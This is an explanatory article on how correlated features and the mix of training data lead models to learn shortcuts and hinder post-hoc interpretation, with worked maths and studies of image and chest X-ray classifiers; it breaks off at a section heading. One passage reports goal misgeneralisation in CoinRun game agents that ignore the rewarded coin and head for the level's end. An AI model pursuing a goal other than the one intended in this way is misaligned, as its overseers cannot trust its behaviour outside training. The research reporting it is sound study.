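# How training data composition and correlated features affect learning and post-hoc interpretability

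## What are correlated features, data composition and post-hoc interpretation?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its builders assemble a *training set*, in the simplest case a large number of inputs paired with their right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs match the answers. The model can learn any pattern that improves the match, whether or not the builders intended it. *Correlated features* are properties of the examples that tend to occur together, so one can stand in for the other. *Data composition* means which sources and kinds of example the training set contains, in what proportions, and which features occur together in it. *Post-hoc interpretation* means trying to explain a trained model that was not built to be explainable.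 Features that always occur together in the training set are hard to distinguish later by studying the model alone.

### A training set is a choice

Most photographs of camels show deserts, and most photographs of cows show pastures. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can therefore usually tell the two animals apart in ordinary photographs by the colour of the ground, but it will then tend to label a cow on yellow ground as a camel. Bell and Wang (2024) treat this as the stock example of the problem in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*.

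Pooling data from different sources can create such a link, as an invented example shows. Suppose the builder has two archives of 500 photographs each. In the farm archive, 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the pictures show grass. In the desert archive, 90% of the animals are camels and 90% of the pictures show sand. Suppose also that the animal is independent of the ground within each archive, so a camel in the farm archive is as likely as a cow to be standing on grass. The pooled set holds 410 cows on grass, 410 camels on sand, 90 cows on sand and 90 camels on grass. Animal and ground are strongly linked in this set, although neither archive contains any link between them.

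The usual measure of such a link is Pearson's correlation coefficient, written ρ (rho). It divides the covariance of two quantities by the product of their standard deviations:

ρ = cov(a, b) / (σ_a σ_b)

The result always lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the two quantities follow an exact upward straight line, −1 means that they follow an exact downward one, and 0 means that they have no straight-line tendency. If we score each photograph 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and 1 for grass and 0 for sand, ρ is 0 within each archive and 0.64 in the pool. The pooled value depends on the mix of archives, and would be 0.39 with 450 photographs from the farm and 50 from the desert.

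Researchers also use "correlated" loosely, for any relationship. Bell and Wang give the example of a café terrace that fills as the weather warms until every table is taken, so the relationship is not linear. A U-shaped relationship can even have a ρ of zero.

Pooling is only one source of spurious correlations. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists others: a training set too small to rule out the simpler of two explanations, some kinds of example greatly outnumbering others, and chance in which examples were sampled. Any deliberate choice of training data, whether by filtering, balancing, reweighting or mixing, is called *curation*. Using all the available data also fixes a composition, but without anyone examining it.

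### Input features and internal features

An *input feature* is a measurable property of an example given to the model, such as a word, a pixel pattern or a blood pressure reading. People who study the insides of models use "feature" differently. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the word sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes the thing in the world that the component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the *vehicle* of the representation and the thing it represents the *content*.

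A neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, passes each input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, and a list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a recognisable property increases or decreases along a single direction in that space. An *internal feature* is a property that the model represents in its activations, usually as such a direction, and the projection of the activations onto the direction measures how strongly the property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this picture of features as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

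A model may also represent more internal features than its activations have dimensions, so that their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. In two dimensions, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. If three directions are spaced 120 degrees apart instead, an input with only the first property, at strength 1, also produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two directions. The large number of properties that researchers have recovered from language models is consistent with superposition, though Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for models of that size.

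The two kinds of feature need not match one to one. Grass can appear in half the photographs without the network having a direction for it, and a network trained on the pooled archives could have a single direction that responds to either cows or grass, a category English has no word for.

### Core and spurious features

A *core feature* is one whose link to the answer holds wherever the model will be used. A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the photographs, the shape of the animal is core, but whether the ground is spurious depends on where the model will be used. If the model will only sort new pictures from the same two archives in the same proportions, the ground is a legitimate clue, and a model that ignored it might do worse on blurred photographs. If the same model is used in a region where cattle graze on dry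 scrub, the ground becomes a shortcut, even though the training data hasn't changed.

Statisticians use a stricter definition, in which a correlation is spurious when neither quantity causes the other. Machine learning researchers mostly do not. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found 12 that used a causal definition. The largest group, 126 papers, used the term for correlations that do not hold in new data. Others used it for clues that seemed irrelevant to the task, harmful, or unlike those a person would use.

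The causal test and the practical one can give different results. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so neither causes the other, yet the relationship is stable and a model could predict tides from the brightness of the night reasonably well. They also point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so the practical test of whether a correlation generalises can only be applied once the settings are specified. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, include the settings in their definition. They assume one distribution of examples for training and another for deployment, and call a part of the input spurious if it adds information about the answer, beyond what the core part gives, in the training distribution but not in the deployment distribution.

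That approach seems right, because it turns a vague accusation into something one can check. But it leaves out some legitimate complaints. A correlation may hold everywhere the model runs and still be one that a lender or an employer should not use. Using context is also not always a fault, since people rely on it too. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, treats it as a fault when the background alone is enough to produce the label, with no such object in the picture.

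### Groups and the worst-group score

A *group* is the set of examples that share an answer and a value of the spurious feature. Two animals and two kinds of ground make four groups. The table gives invented results for a classifier on 1,000 test photographs with the same composition as the pooled archives.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 400 of 410 right (98%) | 36 of 90 right (40%) |
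| **Camel** | 54 of 90 right (60%) | 400 of 410 right (98%) |

*Average accuracy* is the share of all examples that the model gets right, here 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 40% for cows on sand, which is worse than random guessing. If p_g is the share of examples in group g and a_g is the accuracy on that group, average accuracy is the sum of p_g × a_g over all groups, and worst-group accuracy is the smallest a_g. Only the average depends on the proportions p_g. On a test set with 410 photographs in each of the two rare groups and 90 in each of the common ones, the same classifier's average accuracy drops to about 59%, while its worst-group accuracy stays at 40%.

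Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define one group for each combination of an answer and a value of the suspect attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset, which many later researchers have used, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training examples show a waterbird on land. They also use a set of 162,770 celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, of which 1,387 show blond men.

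The worst-group score has two weaknesses. First, someone has to suspect a feature, such as the ground in a photograph or the sex of the person in a portrait, before they can define the groups. Second, the groups that matter are usually small, which makes the score noisy. A score of 40% measured on 90 photographs has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Four ways to examine a finished model

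Post-hoc methods run a separate procedure on a trained model, which makes them widely applicable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) stresses that the explanation is therefore an output of that procedure and may not match what the model computes.

*Feature attribution* scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. Some methods replace a word or a patch of an image with a neutral filler and measure how much the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part of the input.

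A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Concept tests work similarly, using a set of examples that show a concept and a set that do not. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a *latent*. Researchers usually label a latent after training by reading the inputs that activate it most. They do not choose in advance which properties the latents will represent.

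*Training data attribution* estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. Strictly defined, it measures what would change if someone removed those examples and trained the model again. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) attributes this definition to much of the field. Retraining a large model for every question takes far too much compute, so most methods approximate the answer. An alternative that needs less compute is to look up the training examples that the model represents most like its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use this alternative in their own model, but caution in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that similarity is not the same as influence.

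### A target and a bystander

The difficulty that correlation makes for all four can be reduced to two input features, x1 and x2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The target y equals x1 exactly. The other feature, x2, is a bystander: it has no part in producing y and predicts y only because it keeps company with x1. Let the model be a weighted sum,

prediction = w1·x1 + w2·x2,

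so that the right solution is w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. By Tanaka and colleagues' definition x2 would not count as spurious, since it adds nothing once x1 is known. It is still a shortcut in the everyday sense, because a model that leans on x2 does well in training and badly wherever x1 and x2 part company.

When ρ = 1, x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and any other pair that adds up to 1 fit perfectly. Test data in which x1 and x2 are also equal cannot distinguish these models, but on an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the first three predict 1, −1 and 0. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure like this *underspecified*, meaning that it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models can behave very differently in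 use. When ρ is a little below 1, the data favour (1, 0), but only through the few examples in which the two features differ.

Someone who has never seen the training data may want to find out which feature one of these models uses. This is easy to see in a model with two labelled weights, but a large network has no parameter labelled x1, so the investigator has to infer its reliance from its behaviour. On natural inputs, the output moves with both features at once. Artificial inputs can separate them, but the model never saw such inputs in training, and Madsen and colleagues object that its response to them reflects extrapolation rather than the feature's actual role. Examining activations does not remove the ambiguity. If a model stores only x1, a probe for x2 can still use x1 as a substitute, and its output will have a correlation of ρ with the true value of x2. At ρ = 0.9, this would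 look like evidence that the model represents x2. Similarly, an SAE latent that follows x1 will also be active on inputs high in x2, so it could be labelled as either feature. The training examples that taught the model about x1 are also largely the ones that displayed x2.

Even a perfect reading of the model does not show which feature the target depends on. The weights (0, 1) would be correct if y equalled x2, so someone who found them in a trained model could not tell from them whether the model had learned the feature that determines y or one merely correlated with it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related result for importance rankings, where equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders.

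*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures spurious correlation by replacing the core feature with an independent draw, leaving the spurious feature unchanged, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any remaining covariance must come through the spurious feature. For the weighted sum above, this covariance is w2 × ρ. Inspecting the model can provide at most w2, so ρ has to come from the data.

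## Why do correlated features make learning harder?

When two input features rise and fall together, the training data contain plenty of information about their combined effect but little about how much each feature contributes. A model can therefore fit most of the data early in training while still dividing the effect incorrectly between the features. Because the remaining error is small, further training corrects the division slowly. If the features never vary separately, the data cannot determine the correct division, and the one the model learns depends on the training procedure.

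### Two features under gradient descent

Take the target y = x1 and the bystander x2 again, with a correlation of ρ between the two features. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a model, calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. If the error is half the mean squared difference between prediction and target, each step is

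w ← w − η Σ (w − w*)

where η is the step size, w* is the right answer (1, 0), and Σ is the covariance matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and ρ in the other two places.

This matrix has two directions (eigenvectors) along which the weight error shrinks independently. Along (1, 1), both weights rise together, and the eigenvalue is 1 + ρ. Along (1, −1), weight moves from one feature to the other, and the eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. Each step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 − η × eigenvalue, so when ρ is high, the difference between the weights converges more slowly than their sum. The ratio of the eigenvalues, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), is the *condition number*. Increasing the step size η can't fully fix the slow convergence, because above η = 2/(1 + ρ) the error in the sum grows at every step.

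Suppose training starts at (0, 0) with η = 1/(1 + ρ). The first step makes the sum of the weights exactly right. At ρ = 0.9, the weights after that step are (0.526, 0.474), which explain 95.5% of the variance of the target, although nearly half the weight is on the wrong feature. If the correlation then vanished, the same weights would leave 45% of the variance unexplained. While ρ stays at 0.9, each later step removes only about 5% of the remaining weight error.

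| ρ | Condition number | Weights after one step | Variance explained | Unexplained if the correlation vanished | Further steps to cut the weight error 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | (0.667, 0.333) | 88.9% | 22% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 19 | (0.526, 0.474) | 95.5% | 45% | 86 |
| 0.99 | 199 | (0.503, 0.497) | 99.5% | 49% | 915 |

When the correlation is higher, the model has lower error after one step but takes longer to learn the correct weights. Stopping training when the error curve flattened would therefore leave the weights mixed. The best fixed step size, η = 1, only about halves the counts in the last column.

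### Noise, and why the test score hides it

For a problem this small one could skip gradient descent and solve for the weights directly. Correlation would still do harm if the target contained noise. Suppose y is x1 plus random noise of variance σ², and someone fits the two weights to n examples by least squares. The variance of the estimate of w1 is then about

(σ²/n) × 1/(1 − ρ²).

Statisticians call the second factor the *variance inflation factor*. It is 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. With 100 examples and σ = 1, the standard error of w1 is 0.10 without correlation, 0.23 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.71 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, an estimate of 0.3 would be unremarkable even though the true weight is 1, and reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take fifty times as many examples.

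The correlation barely affects predictions on data like the training set, because the errors in the two weights offset each other. If w1 is 0.7 too low, w2 is usually about 0.7 too high, and since x1 and x2 are nearly equal, the prediction hardly changes. On such data, the weight errors add about 2σ²/n to the squared error whatever the value of ρ, which is 2% of the noise variance here. On new data where the two features are independent, the variance inflation factor multiplies that figure, so at ρ = 0.99 the extra error is as large as the noise variance, but a test set from the same source as the training set can't show this increase.

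### Which feature does a neural network learn first?

In 2020 Shah and colleagues reported that neural networks can rely entirely on a simple feature and ignore a complex one that predicts the answer equally well or better. They called this *extreme simplicity bias*. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the test on images with two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to tell apart, such as a car or a truck. When each digit always appeared with the same kind of object in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched test images.

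Pezeshki and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2021, which they called *gradient starvation*. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, under which an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the *margin*, the model's score in favour of the right answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4. Once an easy feature has produced large margins on most of the training set, those examples hardly change the weights, so a feature that they also contain but that the model learns more slowly gets little further training.

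More recent work extends the eigenvalue calculation to networks. The *neural tangent kernel* is a table with an entry for each pair of training examples. Each entry measures how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on the other. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt) over training time t, much as it did along the two directions above. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyze the case of a linear network and clustered data in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. Clusters with more examples produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their distinguishing features sooner.

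Their second result concerns the end of training. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

πm / (s + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m here is the distance of its centre from the origin, and s is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the examples and another with 5%, both with m = 1. If s is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If s is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The large cluster's advantage therefore persists after training only when the examples within clusters are well scattered, as they usually are in real data.

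This result also limits what gradient starvation can explain. One proposed remedy penalises large outputs to keep margins small. Lim and colleagues prove that the penalty leaves the relative weights of the features unchanged with squared error, and that a very strong penalty with the logistic loss leads to those same relative weights. The preference for the shortcut can therefore survive the penalty, so large margins cannot be its only cause.

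For real networks, the researchers measure the *availability* of a labelling, which is how closely it lines up with the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a ResNet-18, a common image network, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels on both Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits. Availability also rose when a telltale patch in the corner of digit images was enlarged from one pixel to seven by seven. These results support the theory, but less strongly than it may seem, because the researchers identified the shortcut labels from a trained network's predictions. Predicting a shortcut before training would be a harder test. They also found that a strong shortcut can hide a weaker one from the measure.

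### A proof for one shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network through its whole training. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The answer is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither entry alone carries information about the answer, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the answer in all but a share q of the examples. The remaining entries are random noise. The network has one hidden layer and trains by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

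Without the shortcut, a network of this kind learns XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to the theorem, if the shortcut is present and the network trains for the number of steps that would have been enough to learn XOR without it, then as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong.

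The proof divides training into phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the weights on the third entry line up in sign with the output weights of their neurons.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar proportional rate, but their head start is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 10 when d is 100.
3. The network soon has large margins on the majority examples. That slows the growth of the shortcut, but it suppresses the growth of the XOR weights far more.

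The third phase is a rigorous case of the starvation that Pezeshki and colleagues described, but the theorem requires strong assumptions. The batches must be large, the initial weights must be small, and q must shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so that counterexamples become vanishingly rare. The theorem covers only a fixed length of training, so the network might still learn XOR later.

With a fixed share of counterexamples, a network that first relies on the shortcut may well go on to learn XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and ten neurons, when the share of counterexamples, q, was large enough, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank, and several neurons picked up XOR around step 500. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network ended up with separate neurons for the two rules. In a simplified model of a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR weight starts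 to grow at the rate 2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q). This rate falls from 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut to 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%, so correction is slower when counterexamples are rarer, as in the linear example.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) conclude that gradient descent on the full training set favours the shortcut, while SGD on small batches favours the core feature. This seems to contradict the theorem, but both results can be true because they apply to different stages of training and different batch sizes. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains one part for each feature, which the XOR network fails to develop in time. The theorem requires batches so large that its SGD behaves much like full gradient descent. In Li and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the network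 learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and random noise in the images increased it.

### When the features never separate

At ρ = 1 the smaller eigenvalue is zero, so gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights. Many pairs of weights fit the data equally well, and the pair that training reaches depends on the starting point and the scale of the features. For example, training from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), but training from (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1). If the second feature is always three times the first, training from zero ends at (0.1, 0.3), and the second feature supplies 90% of every prediction only because its values are larger.

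The best-known demonstration of the same ambiguity in a trained network comes from a video game. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so going to the coin, going to the wall and moving as far right as possible all earned the same reward.

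The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

Counting collected coins can understate the problem, because an agent that heads right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports a success rate of 59.13% for a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, only 3.63 points above the paper's baseline. The paper suggests that skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could account for the margin. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin somewhat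 less often, so the coin may have slightly affected their behavior.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went past it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. The linear example suggests why so few randomised levels might be enough. If x2 equals x1 in 98% of examples and is independent of it in the other 2%, ρ falls only from 1 to 0.98, but the weights (1, 0) become the only perfect fit. Gradient descent will find them, but slowly, because the condition number is 99. Cutting the weight error a hundredfold takes 454 steps.

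The variation does not have to cover every case the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and those agents could find coins anywhere. But no fixed amount of variation is enough for every task. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around the top right corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

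A model can also learn to rely on a shortcut when the correlation is imperfect. In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

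Different parts of one agent can learn different rules without this showing in training performance. The CoinRun agents had two outputs: an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and is used to train the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin. Scores on the original levels could not have distinguished these two rules from each other or from seeking the coin, because all three lead to the same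 place.

### What the network still represents

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water, and tested them on the same kind of birds against plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% match between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. When bird and background always matched in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. This second network had never seen a waterbird on land, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, which reached 95.5%.

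They concluded that much of the fault lies in the network's last layer, which combines the internal features into an answer. Their remedy, *deep feature reweighting*, keeps the rest of the network fixed, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group. On the four standard benchmarks this raised worst-group accuracy at some cost to the average:

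| Task (spurious feature) | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour in celebrity portraits (sex) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another (negation words) | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (mentions of identity groups) | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods designed to resist shortcuts produce better internal features. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO, which trains against the loss of the worst group. After the researchers gave both networks a new last layer, the scores were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across all their datasets, no specialised method kept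 an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training. Most of the benefit of these methods therefore seems to come from weighting the features better. The quality of the features depended much more on the choice of pretraining (earlier training on a larger general dataset).

That last finding also limits what the Waterbirds result shows, because those networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned to recognize birds there. The images with two halves are a stricter test. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the core feature from them with high accuracy, even in networks that scored 0% on the worst group, when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing. When it showed a car or a truck, they could not recover the core feature if the halves always matched, but they could if 1% or 5% of the training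 examples were mismatched. The failure fits the XOR theorem, in which an extreme correlation and a large gap in difficulty together keep the core feature from developing.

Retraining only the last layer has other limits. Image networks tend to classify by texture, while people classify by shape. Retraining the last layer on images without their normal texture raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions, in which a coloured patch was the spurious feature. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly. The paper questions whether a better worst-group score shows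 that spurious features have stopped influencing the predictions.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer on held-out data clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data was better balanced by group than the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. They also gave the ordinary networks the held-out data, so that both methods used the same number of examples. Some previous studies had reported gains even when the held-out data had not been balanced by group. Those gains came mostly from hidden balancing, such as giving more weight to the examples that the first network got wrong, which tend to be the ones where the shortcut fails.

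## When does adding data make a model worse, and does rebalancing repair it?

Retraining the last layer helped mainly when groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data. One could also rebalance the training set itself, or avoid unbalancing it. The imbalance often comes from merging data from several sources to get a larger training set.

### Merging two hospitals

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 chest scans, 100 of them from patients with a certain disease, and hospital B has 1,000 scans, 800 of them from patients with the disease. The two hospitals' scanners produce recognisably different images, but within each hospital the look of the image is unrelated to disease. The merged set has four groups:

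| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 100 | 900 |
| **Hospital B** | 800 | 200 |

The correlation between hospital and disease is now 0.70. A rule that labels every scan from A healthy and every scan from B diseased is right on 1,700 of the 2,000 scans, or 85%, but it misclassifies every diseased patient at A and every healthy patient at B.

A real model would also look at the lungs. Suppose the visible signs of disease add up to a score that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 in healthy patients and 2 in diseased ones. Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of disease are 1 to 9 at A and 4 to 1 at B. To be right as often as possible, a model that recognises the hospital should call a scan from A diseased only if the score favours disease by more than 9 to 1, which means a score above 2.10. At B, a score above 0.31 is enough. A model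 trained on one hospital has seen only one rate of disease, so it applies the same cut-off everywhere. With unlimited data in these proportions, the accuracies would be:

| Training data | Diseased, A | Healthy, A | Diseased, B | Healthy, B | Average on merged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 46% | 98% | 46% | 98% | 75% |
| B only | 95% | 62% | 95% | 62% | 77% |
| A and B | 46% | 98% | 95% | 62% | 91% |
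| A and B, four equal groups | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Adding A's scans to B's raises average accuracy from 77% to 91% but lowers worst-group accuracy from 62% to 46%. Adding B's scans to A's also raises average accuracy but leaves worst-group accuracy unchanged. The results differ because the model trained only on B's scans has a low cut-off that catches most diseased patients at A, while the model trained on both sets has a high one.

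The merged model is acceptable if it will only run at these two hospitals, with these rates of disease, and only the average matters. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, in which relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training data. But at a third hospital with scanners like A's and patients like B's, the merged model would miss more than half the cases of disease.

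### The same merger with real X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this on four public chest X-ray collections (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They used nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, any of the seven, and no finding. Disease rates differed widely between collections, from 1.3% to 6.8% of images for pneumonia and from 1.2% to 26% for edema (fluid in the lungs).

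The researchers trained two networks for each label and each ordered pair of collections, one on the first collection alone and one on both. They tested each network on diseased and healthy patients from both collections and recorded its accuracy on the worst of these four groups. The network trained on more data did worse in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). This is unexpected because the added images came from the same hospital as two of the four test groups. When the researchers kept the training set size fixed, so that the second hospital's images replaced some of the first's, the share rose to 51%.

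A share near one half is also roughly what chance would produce if the second hospital made no difference, so the count alone is weak evidence of harm. The pattern of errors is better evidence. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on the groups a hospital-only rule would get right and fell on the groups it would get wrong. A general change in the network's ability to read lungs would not explain this split. For most diseases, the loss was also larger when the added hospital had less disease than the original one, as when A joins B in the invented example.

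The networks could easily identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each X-ray, a network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest 99.6% of the time. Linear classifiers could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the activations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from those networks' training data. Classifiers using the same activations were 70–80% accurate on the disease itself.

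### Why the pooled test score looks good

Using the shortcut raises a model's score on a test set drawn from the same merged sources. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both, and kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana as an outside test set. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

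They measured performance with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased scan higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
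| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. Most pairs of a diseased and a healthy scan in the pool come from different hospitals, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. In the invented merger, 73% of diseased-healthy pairs match a diseased scan from B with a healthy one from A, which gives the hospital-only rule an AUC of 0.85. On the real images, a rule using only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

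The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network scored there. Zech and colleagues stress the fall from its internal score of 0.931. Pooling inflated that internal score, but there is no evidence in these figures that it made the network worse elsewhere. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the score there runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and a moderate gain or loss can't be ruled out.

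In a second experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of composition by assembling sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. The intervals for the Indiana scores again overlap, but only the unequal sets produced a clear gap between internal and external scores.

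Using data from only one hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates in the two departments were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. When the researchers later looked through the images, they discovered that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Removing known clues to the source may not be enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks that used traces of the data source to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia, even after the researchers had dealt with large age differences and low-resolution images and had cropped each picture to the lungs.

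### When extra data helps

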